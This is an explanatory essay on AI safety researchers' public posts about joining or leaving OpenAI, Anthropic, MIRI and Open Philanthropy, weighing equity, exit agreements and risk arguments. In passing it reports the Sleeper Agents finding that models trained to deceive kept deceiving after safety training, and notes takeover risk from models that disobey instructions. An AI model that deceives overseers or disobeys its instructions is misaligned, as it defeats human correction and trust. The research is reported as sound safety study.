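# Public posts in which AI safety researchers explain why they join or leave an organisation

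## What these posts are, and Evan Hubinger's 2023 example

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Some AI safety researchers publish their reasons when they change jobs, which is rare in other professions. A joining post explains why someone is taking a job, and a leaving post explains why someone is quitting one. Many of these posts appear on LessWrong or the EA Forum, two public discussion sites where much of the field posts and comments, and others on personal blogs.

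Most of these posts are about whether to work at a frontier AI company, meaning one that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, sets out the dilemma at length. A safety researcher inside such a company gets stronger models to study, more computing power, and direct contact with the people who write the company's safety policies. But the company is also trying to build the systems the researcher worries about, and competition gives it strong reasons to hurry.

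Safety work has this problem too. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. It made models easier to control but also more useful, and so arguably sped up the whole field. People in the field use "capabilities work" to mean research that makes models more powerful, and "race dynamics" to mean the pressure competing companies feel to move faster and spend less on safety.

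A well-known hire can also lend a company credibility. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced in June 2022 that he would spend a year at OpenAI. In *OpenAI!*, he addressed the concern that the company was hiring him only for the credibility his name would bring. He replied that he couldn't prove otherwise, and that people would have to judge by his work.

Frontier companies pay partly in equity (company shares), which usually vests, meaning that employees own it only after working there for a set time. 80,000 Hours warns that some people stay longer than they think they should because of this. Shares also create a conflict of interest, because a personal stake could bias judgements that employees are supposed to make fairly, such as whether their employer is dangerous. Contracts can restrict what people say about these issues. A non-disparagement agreement bars a current or former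 employee from criticising the company, and publication review lets the company read or approve what an employee publishes.

### Four organisations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked for years on the theory of alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes how it later turned to public communication and policy, after its leaders grew more pessimistic about solving alignment in time.

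Open Philanthropy was a large philanthropic funder that worked mainly with the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and now advises other donors too (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, a foundation now controls the business, which is a public benefit corporation.

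Anthropic makes the Claude models. People who had left OpenAI, partly over differences about safety, founded it in 2021. It too is a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. Experts interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) said that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures that good. This leeway became a more pressing issue on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed to sell shares to the public.

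### The case for publishing one's reasons

The people whose departures from OpenAI led to Anthropic gave little explanation for leaving. In the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, readers used tweets and LinkedIn profiles to work out who else had left with Amodei, who became Anthropic's chief executive. A later commenter noted that about 90 per cent of the people named in the thread had ended up at Anthropic. Anyone deciding in those months whether to apply to OpenAI could find out who had left, but very little about why.

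In spring 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI at around the same time, invited questions from the public in *AMA*. One reader asked whether there was a particular reason for the departures, and whether people interested in alignment should still apply there. Christiano answered that he had left largely to do more conceptual and theoretical work. His reason was about him rather than OpenAI, and without it a reader might easily have taken his departure for a protest.

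One purpose of these posts is to prevent that sort of misreading. A move looks like an endorsement of the new employer or a verdict on the old one, and the author can say how far either is true. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage said he was answering questions about his departure so that discussion of it would be more accurate. A second purpose is to let other people check the argument. Few will do so in depth, but strangers can at least "spot-check" a written case, a term Joe Carlsmith uses in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) about the long public analyses Open Philanthropy used to produce. Someone with a similar offer can also reuse the reasoning or find a flaw in it.

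An early statement of something like this norm appears in a comment on *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, a post by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who went from an internship at OpenAI to MIRI in 2019. MIRI kept research private by default at that time. The commenter quoted a warning they had given a friend, "Do not accept secrets lightly." They argued that someone who takes on the wrong secret can no longer tell people the true reasons for their beliefs, and may find that public discussion takes too much effort to bother with.

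Hubinger addressed that risk in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* (2019), a post of only a few paragraphs. He said he had discussed the secrecy policy with MIRI and they had agreed to make an exception for his research, under which he would publish anything he didn't think posed a meaningful risk. He also said that the move reflected no real change in his beliefs about AI safety, and that he would keep working with people elsewhere, including at OpenAI and DeepMind. Readers could therefore learn what he had agreed to and later check whether he kept publishing.

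Publishing has limits as a check. The author chooses which reasons to include, and posts usually come out after the decision, when criticism can no longer change it. Six questions help a reader to see what an author has put in and what is missing:

1. What reasons does the author give?
2. How does the author judge the organisation?
3. What does the author disclose about pay, equity and legal limits?
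4. Who read the draft?
5. Which alternatives did the author reject?
6. What would make the author reverse the decision?

Pay and contracts matter because they can bias a person's judgement or stop them from reporting it. Draft readers matter because a blunt friend may have caught a bad argument, or an employer may have had an argument removed. An author who is taking a job can answer the last question with an exit condition, something they say would make them leave. This is the easiest answer for outsiders to check against later events.

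### Hubinger joins Anthropic

Three years after his MIRI post, Hubinger published *Why I'm joining Anthropic* (2023) in early January, the week before he started there as a safety researcher. It takes about two minutes to read.

He begins with four disclaimers about the move: he has nothing in particular against MIRI, he doesn't endorse everything Anthropic does, he isn't giving up theoretical safety research, and his beliefs about AI safety haven't changed in any substantive way. The last nearly repeats his 2019 post, and it makes the decision easier to interpret, because if his beliefs are the same, the circumstances must have changed.

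Hubinger wrote that "things are heating up" and that he wanted to be closer to the action. He found current language models "quite scary" and thought much work remained to understand exactly how, and what to do about it. He planned to split his time between theory and experiment, and expected that being near current models would help with both. Access is one half of the dilemma, and his argument about it is the strongest part of the post, since a researcher outside the company in 2023 could not easily study how its models came out of training.

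He then turns to Anthropic itself, praising it first for doing a good deal of capabilities work without publishing it, which he calls a "costly signal". The idea is that any company can claim good intentions, so observers should look for actions that a less well-meaning company would lose too much by imitating. In October 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defined the term more narrowly as a statement or action for which the sender will suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss if it fails to follow through. One variety, which CSET calls tying hands, is a public commitment. Another is the sunk cost, where the sender accepts the loss from the start.

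Unpublished research looks most like a sunk cost, because Anthropic's researchers gave up the credit that papers bring and the company gave up some advertising. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) proposes a useful test, fakeability, which is how easily someone can send a signal without doing the thing it stands for. This signal is not very hard to fake, since a company that cared only about profit would also have reason to keep its best methods from competitors. An outsider can't easily tell whether silence about capabilities comes from caution or trade secrecy.

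There was a better example that Hubinger doesn't mention. According to NDTV, Amodei said on a podcast in 2026 that Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and held it back for fear of setting off an arms race. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports that, by his account, Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI because of the decision. Trade secrecy explains that choice much less well, since a company that wanted only profit would sell its product. However, this account of the motive comes from Anthropic's own chief executive, and it flatters the company.

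Neither kind of restraint committed Anthropic to future restraint. After it released Claude 3 in 2024, LessWrong users argued about whether it had broken a promise. To clarify the complaint, one commenter on *Anthropic AI made the right call* wrote that, according to Dustin Moskovitz, Amodei had committed to him that Anthropic would not "meaningfully advance the frontier", and that senior staff had privately given safety people a similar impression, though nobody had quotations. The argument was hard to settle because the supposed promise had never been public. Hubinger's 2023 post praised Anthropic's past behaviour but didn't predict what the company would do later.

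Hubinger acknowledges that Anthropic is "undoubtedly" improving its models' capabilities and that this "absolutely has negative externalities" (harms that fall on outsiders), for example by increasing competition between labs. He explains in one sentence why the work might be worth it anyway.

### When does a pessimist gain from a riskier strategy?

Hubinger's estimates of existential risk, the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, are "on the pessimistic side". He argues that high-variance bets often make sense for someone with that outlook, especially alongside measures that limit the downside, such as not publishing capabilities advances. His example of a high-variance bet is building cutting-edge models to do cutting-edge safety research and gain leverage over other labs.

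The logic is the same as when a football team, a goal down with five minutes left, sends its goalkeeper forward. Losing by two is no worse than losing by one, so anything that widens the range of results helps.

A toy calculation, which isn't in the post, illustrates the conditions. It assumes that humanity survives if the margin, meaning the amount of safety the world achieves minus the amount it needs, is above zero. If the margin follows a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the chance of survival is Φ(*m*/*s*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a pessimist puts *m* at −1 and *s* at 1, the chance is 16 per cent, and a bet that doubles *s* raises it to 31 per cent. For an optimist who puts *m* at +1, the same bet lowers the chance from 84 per cent to 69 per cent.

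So the argument works only for people who think failure is more likely than not, at least when the curve is symmetric. Many people who call themselves worried don't think that. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, doubling the spread would raise it to about 34 per cent. Hubinger gives no figure for his own estimate, so readers can't tell whether he thought failure was more likely than not.

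The calculation also assumed that the bet doesn't change the mean, but Hubinger has just conceded that it does. If Anthropic's presence makes the race faster, *m* drops. In the pessimist's case above, a drop of 1 cancels the benefit of doubling the spread, and a drop of 1.5 leaves the chance at 11 per cent, worse than before the bet. Whether the bet helps therefore depends on the size of the harm to the mean relative to the gain in spread, and the post has no estimate of either. Keeping advances unpublished reduces the harm, but rivals can still feel pressure from a competitor's products.

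Matuschak (2023), in *Anthropic*, recorded an objection on the same point from Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong. Habryka wrote that the plan isn't inherently doomed but relies on trusting Anthropic's leadership, and that without that trust it amounts only to "adding another player to an AI arms race". In terms of the toy model, the good half of the curve is believable only if one trusts the leaders, and without that trust the bet has only a downside.

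Two more assumptions about the downside are questionable. A catastrophe that comes five years sooner deprives everyone of those five years and of whatever other people might have done with them, whereas the football team loses nothing by conceding again. The reasoning also holds up less well when several groups follow it. If several groups of pessimists each found a frontier company on these grounds, several more companies will be racing, and one careless company may be enough to cause a disaster.

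Even if the variance argument justifies Anthropic's existence, it doesn't show much about what one more researcher adds. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an EA Forum post against joining the labs, doubts that one more hire improves the odds much. It adds that a binding agreement might stop the researcher from taking important insights outside the company. The main support for Hubinger's own decision is the point about access to models. The company's bet matters to his case as a reply, though an incomplete one, to the charge that he was joining the wrong side. He seems to have known this, since his overall verdict is that Anthropic's strategy "seems reasonable to me, but I am quite uncertain".

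### The six questions, and what came after

The post covers Hubinger's reasons and his judgement of the organisation well for its length, and it includes a real concession. It covers little else. Hubinger doesn't mention salary, equity or contract terms. His silence about publication is the oddest omission, because in 2019 he had told readers exactly what he had agreed with MIRI. In 2023 he praised his new employer for not publishing some of its work, but didn't say whether it could stop him from publishing his own. (Seven months earlier, Aaronson had at least told readers that he had signed a non-disclosure agreement.) Hubinger doesn't name anyone who read a draft. The only alternative he mentions is staying at MIRI, where he kept an affiliation as a research associate, and he doesn't explain why another lab or an independent position would have been worse. He also doesn't say what would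 make him leave his new employer.

Hubinger's post received 120 points on LessWrong, a warm reception, but its page on the Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical research, shows two comments. The first asked what MIRI should do differently, and Hubinger replied that it should hire more researchers because its hiring bar was too high. The exchange shows no sign that anyone checked his reasoning, which may be the purpose of publishing it. Aaronson's announcement drew 222 responses, on a blog with a much broader readership.

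Hubinger added a line inviting anyone with an Anthropic offer to message him and talk it through. Such conversations may have helped people with similar offers more than the text did, but they leave no public record.

Hubinger's later work fits the plan he announced. By January 2024 he had introduced Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which he leads, and posted *Sleeper Agents*, the sort of experiment he had said he wanted to be close enough to do. *Sleeper Agents* reports that language models trained to deceive kept doing so after safety training. He also kept arguing in public. In forum debates he defended Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which ties the training of stronger models to safety conditions, but wrote that its current safeguards were not sufficient to prevent existential risk.

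Even so, his view of the company seems to have become more favourable. In 2023 Hubinger was "quite uncertain" about its strategy. In a later forum comment he called the company "very good", and reminded readers to weigh his opinion knowing that he worked there. He may have learned things inside that justified the change, or the job may have influenced him in the way 80,000 Hours warns about. The 2023 post doesn't say what would have made him leave, so outsiders can't use it to tell which explanation is right. He still worked there in 2026, when he publicly responded to a colleague's resignation, and his forum profile still links to the 2023 post.

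## Leaving OpenAI in 2024: Miles Brundage and Richard Ngo

Hubinger didn't tell his readers what was in his contract, and people who left OpenAI before late May 2024 often couldn't disclose what was in theirs. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (aysja, 2024), the company had since at least 2017 asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or do anything else that might damage its finances or reputation. If they refused, OpenAI threatened to take back their vested shares or make them unsellable.

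OpenAI was in effect asking people to stay silent to keep money they had already earned. Preventing them from selling their shares could hurt them nearly as much as taking the shares away. OpenAI's stock didn't trade on an exchange, and staff sold it mainly through tender offers, which are sales the company arranges. Richard Ngo, then a governance researcher at OpenAI, said on the EA Forum that these came every year or two.

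The agreements were also secret. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who broke the story on 17 May 2024, wrote that a former employee would violate the agreement just by admitting it existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). A secret ban like this makes friendly farewells hard to interpret. That same week Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left with a post saying he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) People outside OpenAI could not tell whether he fully meant what he wrote.

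Criticism was easier to believe than praise, since the agreements discouraged only criticism. On the day of Piper's story, Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Sutskever, explained his own resignation in a thread on X. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quoted his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for some time, until they "reached a breaking point". He ended by asking the colleagues who remained at OpenAI to change its culture, and said he was counting on them.

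### How the agreements came out, and what changed

The secrecy ended because Daniel Kokotajlo, another governance researcher, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million. On LessWrong, the user simeon c suggested that AI safety funders make up part of the loss so that others leaving in future would also refuse. Kokotajlo clarified in the thread that he still wasn't completely free to speak, because he had signed something when he joined.

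Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as writing, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Piper's follow-up story then showed Altman's signature on company documents that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity, though he may not have read them closely.

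On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel any vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It was also releasing most of them from the non-disparagement terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Agreements that bound both sides stayed in force. One LessWrong reader pointed out that if OpenAI had quietly left some people out of the release, they still couldn't tell anyone.

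Anthropic faced similar questions that summer. McCandlish, one of its cofounders, wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had never tied such agreements to vested equity. McCandlish said the company had included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default and in some contracts outside the US, but had been removing them since 1 June. Anyone who had signed such an agreement was now free to say so, and the company regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". Habryka replied that the agreements he knew of were perfectly clear and forbade people to mention them. McCandlish answered that Anthropic wasn't claiming it had never offered a confidential agreement. Some of its former staff could therefore also have been bound for a time by agreements they weren't allowed to mention.

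People released from non-disparagement terms can still be bound by confidentiality agreements. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help because it protects people who report lawbreaking, and the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the public allegations were thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the press was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the signatories' agreements might explain this lack of detail. Someone leaving OpenAI after May 2024 could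 probably call the company reckless and keep their shares, but might not be free to give the details that would persuade a sceptic.

The law has helped only a little since then. California passed a frontier AI law with whistleblower protections in 2025, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. There was still no federal equivalent in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues were urging Congress to broaden the bills before it. The next month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

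### Brundage's three reasons

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, five months after the agreements came to light. He had worked there for more than six years, most recently as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, advising the executives and the board. He published his post, written as questions and answers, a few days before his job ended.

Brundage's first reason for leaving was a lack of time and freedom to publish. OpenAI had become so prominent, and people reviewed its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He didn't object to review as such, and had helped to write several versions of OpenAI's policy on it, but he wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much". Fortune (2024) described a related dispute, in which Altman criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for coauthoring a safety paper that implicitly criticised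 the company. Brundage gave no example of a paper he had been unable to publish. An example would have helped readers judge whether the limits protected trade secrets or OpenAI's image.

Brundage's second reason for leaving was bias. He wrote that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working there every day, and that people are right to question policy ideas from industry given the financial conflicts of interest. He was sure that some bias had crept into his own analysis. The same concern applies to policy researchers who stayed.

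Third, Brundage had done much of what he set out to do. He had already told the executives and the board about the gaps he saw at OpenAI, and he believed he could do more from outside to prepare the rest of the world. Some readers took this as a veiled complaint that OpenAI wasn't listening to him. They may be right, but advice also becomes less useful as more of it is given, and the post doesn't show which explanation is correct. He declined to rank the three reasons, saying only that each had played some role.

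In answer to a question about readiness, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world wasn't ready either. Quoted alone, the first claim makes him sound more alarmed than he was. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find it controversial, and he distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time. He didn't say whether the companies were on track, which he thought depended on safety culture, regulation, and how hard the technical problems turn out to be. He praised recent additions to OpenAI's board as a step in the right direction, but thought the remaining gaps were big enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

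Brundage wrote that people should work at OpenAI "in many/most cases", even on capabilities, provided they used their influence to push for safety. He argued that regulation determines little of what a frontier company does, so the culture among its staff determines a great deal. In a parting message, he told colleagues that they had an obligation to speak up and that people usually overestimate the downsides of doing so. His advice to work at OpenAI is in tension with his second reason for leaving, since anyone who takes it will acquire the bias he wanted to escape. He addressed this by saying that policy research, more than safety or security work, is often better done outside the company.

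The advice also gave him a reason to be tactful. If he thought OpenAI needed careful people, a harsher post would have scared off the people he hoped would apply. Readers can't tell how much of the post's warmth is due to this motive.

### Sam Altman's input on the draft

Brundage thanked 29 people for input on earlier versions of the post. They included Altman, other OpenAI staff such as Jason Kwon and Pamela Mishkin, and outsiders such as the economist Tyler Cowen. A chief executive rarely gives input on a leaving post, and Altman's involvement could make readers suspect that OpenAI toned this one down.

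People who read drafts of Brundage's post may have persuaded him to soften a phrase, add a qualification or cut an example, but nobody has published the earlier versions, so it isn't known whether they did. The published post still includes the lines that a communications department would most want to remove, about readiness and the limits on publishing. Brundage's claim that OpenAI's leadership wouldn't dispute the "not ready" verdict is more credible because Altman, the person best placed to correct it, gave input on the post.

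The post doesn't include the list of gaps that Brundage had given the board. Confidentiality would probably have kept the list out no matter who read the draft. In any case, within days he would be a former employee, freer to publish a blunter version. One LessWrong commenter later observed that his blogging since leaving had included a lot of harsh words for OpenAI.

OpenAI had offered Brundage's next project funding, API credits (free use of its models by other software) and early access to new models, and had assured him that it would not review his publications in return. An open offer like that can lead a writer to soften a draft that nobody else edits, so it could have mattered more than editing. Brundage disclosed the offer and said he hadn't decided whether to accept it, because doing so might compromise his independence or the appearance of it. The disclosure was the most useful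 thing he did for a sceptical reader, because it gave them something specific to check.

### From six topics to one

Brundage said he would start or join a nonprofit and work on AI policy. He listed six research interests, from forecasting AI progress to governing computing hardware, and predicted he would later narrow them to one or two. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit he had cofounded the year before to promote outside audits of frontier AI companies. The idea came from the second topic on his list, where he had asked how companies could prove they were being safe without giving away valuable secrets.

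AVERI is a think tank and doesn't plan to become an auditing firm, though it has some pilot audits in mind. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that by its launch AVERI had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff and two years of work. At the same time, Brundage and more than 30 coauthors published a paper that sorts audits into four levels. The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that AI companies already pay for, and the highest would be rigorous enough for countries to rely on in a treaty.

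Brundage seems to have turned the 2024 worry about independence into a real constraint on AVERI's funding, even if AVERI remains close to the industry. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he named the funders, and none is a frontier AI company. No single donor provides most of the money. He mentioned OpenAI only as one of five companies that had offered API credits, and didn't say whether AVERI had accepted them. Some of the donors are non-executive employees and former employees of frontier companies, who may well still own shares in the businesses that AVERI wants audited.

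In 2024, Brundage treated the lack of regulation as a reason for conscientious people to join OpenAI, because so much depended on the staff. In 2026, he told Kahn that companies "kind of write their own rules", and this time he meant it as a reason for outsiders to check them. The two views are compatible, but someone who read only the first might have taken a job because of it.

Others have since taken up the cause. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that by September 2026 independent auditors were becoming a key part of plans to rein in frontier AI, although the systems were evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. It is hard to say how much of this is due to Brundage.

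### Ngo's message, and what readers made of it

Ngo resigned three weeks after Brundage, who had been his boss. Ngo had joined OpenAI from DeepMind in 2021 and was well known in AI safety, partly as a coauthor of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. He explained his decision in a short Slack message to colleagues, which he then shared on X. Both departures drew a far smaller audience than a resignation would in 2026.

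In the text that Data Center Dynamics published, Ngo wrote, "There was no single main driver of my decision." He still had many unanswered questions about the past year, which made it "harder" for him to trust that his work at OpenAI would do the world good in the long run. The "making AGI" part of OpenAI's mission of making AGI go well seemed to be on track, but he had gradually realised how much harder it was to contribute to the "go well" part. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* also noted that Ngo had really enjoyed his time at the company, and that he closed by hoping his colleagues would handle the rising stakes with integrity.

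Ngo didn't list the questions. In the twelve months up to November 2024, OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated Altman, Leike resigned, and the exit agreements came to light. He could have meant any of these.

Commenters in a LessWrong thread in early 2025 disagreed about how to read Ngo's statement. One claimed that very few safety researchers had quit a leading lab to protest against poor safety policies. Another replied that around six had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk when they left, and that nearly everyone who left in the past year, including Ngo and Brundage, had done so with a big public message. A third didn't think that either man's stated reasons included safety policies. The second commenter conceded the point about Brundage's statement, but had a "very different read" of Ngo's.

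Then a former OpenAI employee joined in, apparently Ngo himself, since the others were arguing about his message. He distinguished two reasons that they had conflated, saying that "OpenAI leadership being untrustworthy" had been a significant factor in his leaving and that bad safety policies had not. If policies had been the reason, he explained, he would first have tried harder to find out what security measures OpenAI had, and would have raised specific objections internally. He wished OpenAI had better security, but he thought that many policies safety people had pushed for, himself included, were mostly "kayfabe", a wrestling term for staged pretence, and were more valuable as costly signals than for their direct effects.

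He considered the exit agreements a matter of how a lab governs itself, though he accepted that someone else might reasonably call them a safety policy. Another participant agreed that part of the argument had arisen because some people used the term more broadly than others.

In his original message, Ngo said he had found it harder to trust that his own work would do good, but he didn't mention OpenAI's leaders. One reader took the message as a protest about safety policy, and another could take it as a researcher's decision that he would be more useful elsewhere. Both readings missed the main point, which was whether the leaders could be trusted. This matters to someone with an offer from OpenAI, because a company can replace a bad policy, but a better one is of little use if the people in charge can't be trusted to keep it.

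Ngo had decent reasons to be tactful. He was writing to colleagues he liked, and someone with unanswered questions may not have the evidence for an accusation. Still, the clearest statement of why he left appeared some months later, deep in a comment thread on another topic, where most people who had read the resignation would never see it.

### Shares, alternatives and changing one's mind

On the rest of the six questions, Brundage's post does better than Ngo's message, which was much shorter and served a different purpose. But both leave out equity. Brundage raised financial conflicts of interest as a general problem without saying whether he still held OpenAI shares. Ngo had said in an undated EA Forum comment that a post persuaded him to sell $200,000 more of his OpenAI shares than he otherwise would have, so that he could donate the money sooner.

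Neither man told readers whether he had signed anything when he left. This was an odd omission after the events of May, and a single sentence would have fixed it. Both wrote warmly about OpenAI, and readers would have had more reason to believe them if they had said they were free to criticise it.

Ngo didn't name any draft readers. Brundage discussed whether to stay or leave, and whether to start a nonprofit or join one, but not whether to join another AI company or return to government, where he had once worked. About his own options, Ngo said only that he planned "mostly-independent" research on governance and alignment. He did become an independent researcher, according to the podcast Manifold. In December 2025 he published a book of science fiction stories, *The Gentle Romance*.

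Someone who is already leaving can't say what would make them leave, but they could say what the company would have to change before they would go back or recommend it to a friend. Brundage already recommended OpenAI. Good answers to Ngo's questions about the previous year might have made a difference to him, but he kept the questions to himself, so outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI ever answered them.

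## Joining Anthropic in 2025: Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic about two months after Ngo resigned, was also slow to explain his move, taking half a year to give his reasons in public. He had been quicker in April 2024, when he left Open Philanthropy, which he had cofounded, for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He posted his reasons on the EA Forum that same day. He wrote that he no longer did much grantmaking and that confusion about this was a problem, especially as he was married to the president of a major AI company. He said Carnegie would give him freedom and an audience outside his usual circle. He planned to keep working on a framework for spotting early signs of dangerous AI, with "precommitments" to have protections ready in time or to pause.

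Karnofsky published no post explaining his move when he joined Anthropic in January 2025. LessWrong readers confirmed it from his LinkedIn profile and a Harvard web page while his own website still listed Carnegie. One reader said Karnofsky had told several private Slack groups a few weeks earlier. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025), published in Fortune on 13 February, reported that the company hadn't announced the hiring either. Anthropic confirmed to Fortune that he was working on its responsible scaling policy.

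Readers had good reason to want an explanation from Karnofsky, because his family held a large stake in Anthropic through his wife and he was now helping to write the rules that could slow the company down. He had disclosed the marriage in 2024, but the new job made the conflict of interest much more direct.

### Karnofsky's reasons, six months later

Karnofsky explained his decision in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025. He began by saying that the job suited him partly because he wasn't a neutral party. A nonprofit's main advantage is its neutrality, he argued, but nobody would see him as neutral wherever he worked, "and rightly so". That is fair, but it can't explain the timing of his move, because he was already married to Anthropic's president when he chose Carnegie.

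His view of Anthropic had changed more. A few years earlier he had doubted that a company could stay at the frontier and still put safety first, but he now thought Anthropic was doing both. He described three ways such a company can reduce risk. It can make safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy. It can attract talented people by being responsible, so rivals have to compete on safety too. It can also tell the world how the most powerful models behave. 80,000 Hours also mentioned the recent growth in well-defined safety projects as a factor in his decision.

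Karnofsky did not accept that every frontier company would slow down if the others did. Some people who believe this think it is wrong to work at one, because each company that races makes a deal to slow down harder to reach. Karnofsky thought that too many of the companies don't believe in the risks, or don't mind them, and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. Even if everyone who shared his worries left the industry, he thought that progress would slow only slightly and that the overall effect would be bad.

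This argument is in some tension with his hopes for Anthropic's example, because rivals who care so little about the risks seem unlikely to copy its safety measures. Karnofsky's answer is mostly that a company that refuses to slow down may still adopt a safeguard that demands little of it or helps it to hire. Almost all the leading companies have adopted some version of the responsible scaling policy, an idea he helped develop in 2023, which is some evidence for this. But the same reasoning implies that Anthropic's example will spread undemanding precautions much more easily than demanding ones such as a pause.

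When the host asked for questions on Twitter, the most popular one by far was what level of capability would make Anthropic stop. Karnofsky answered only for himself and said it wouldn't be a capability level. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would say, "I don't want to be a part of this." If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve, and whether other companies and governments would take it seriously or laugh and carry on. He didn't think he could draw a line in advance. This may well be a sensible way to decide, but it gives outsiders little to check, because a company is much more likely to face unclear signs than clear ones.

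The host estimated the family's stake at tens of millions of dollars, possibly hundreds of millions. Karnofsky called the concern "totally legitimate". He said he had never cared much about money but didn't expect anyone to believe him, and that people shouldn't trust him in general. He said they could judge an AI company by its whole record, or trust none of them. He was open about the problem but offered no arrangement to reduce it. The interview had an advantage over a written post because the host could raise questions an author might have skipped.

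### Carlsmith's post

Carlsmith, a philosopher, explained his move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, which he published on 3 November 2025, about two weeks before his first day at Anthropic. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead the team that examined the organisation's main beliefs about AI. His post is far longer than Hubinger's, and his recording of it lasts 32 minutes.

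Carlsmith was going to help design Claude's "constitution", a document that describes how the model should behave. He wasn't confident that this was the best way for him to help the world through the transition to advanced AI, but he found it plausible enough to try. He also wanted to see frontier AI development up close after years of writing about it.

Carlsmith considered an objection to his work on Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*. Most of the risk of an AI takeover may come from models that disobey their instructions, and better instructions don't help with those. He gave this some weight, but replied that a model could also do terrible harm by following badly written instructions, as in the story of King Midas. He added that there are many unclear cases between obeying and disobeying, and that the document could affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. *Claude's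 Constitution* also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect its ideals.

### Is Anthropic good for the world, and does it have to be?

Carlsmith then addressed the objection that nobody should work at Anthropic because it does more harm than good, by adding to race dynamics and building dangerous systems. He tentatively thought Anthropic was net positive. In his view, frontier companies can do some valuable things that others can't, Anthropic was unusually likely to do them, and this outweighed the harm it adds. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. He was less sure of all this than he wanted to be.

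In a footnote to *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith listed valuable things Anthropic could do. Some would cost it little and may even help its reputation, such as research on making frontier models safe and public demonstrations of alarming behaviour. Others could lose it most of its business, such as supporting a pause or "freaking out at the right time". He added that he was wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing such things at a crippling commercial cost. His case therefore has to rest mainly on the actions that cost Anthropic little, as Karnofsky's does. It isn't obvious that published research and good industry norms are enough to make up for a faster race, and Carlsmith didn't estimate the size of either effect.

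The thought experiment doesn't add much, for a reason Carlsmith pointed out. If Anthropic didn't exist, its staff would be doing something else, and some might be doing safety work in government, at nonprofits or at other AI companies. It is hard to have a reliable feeling about that world. "Net positive" is a reasonable guess, but the post doesn't show it is true.

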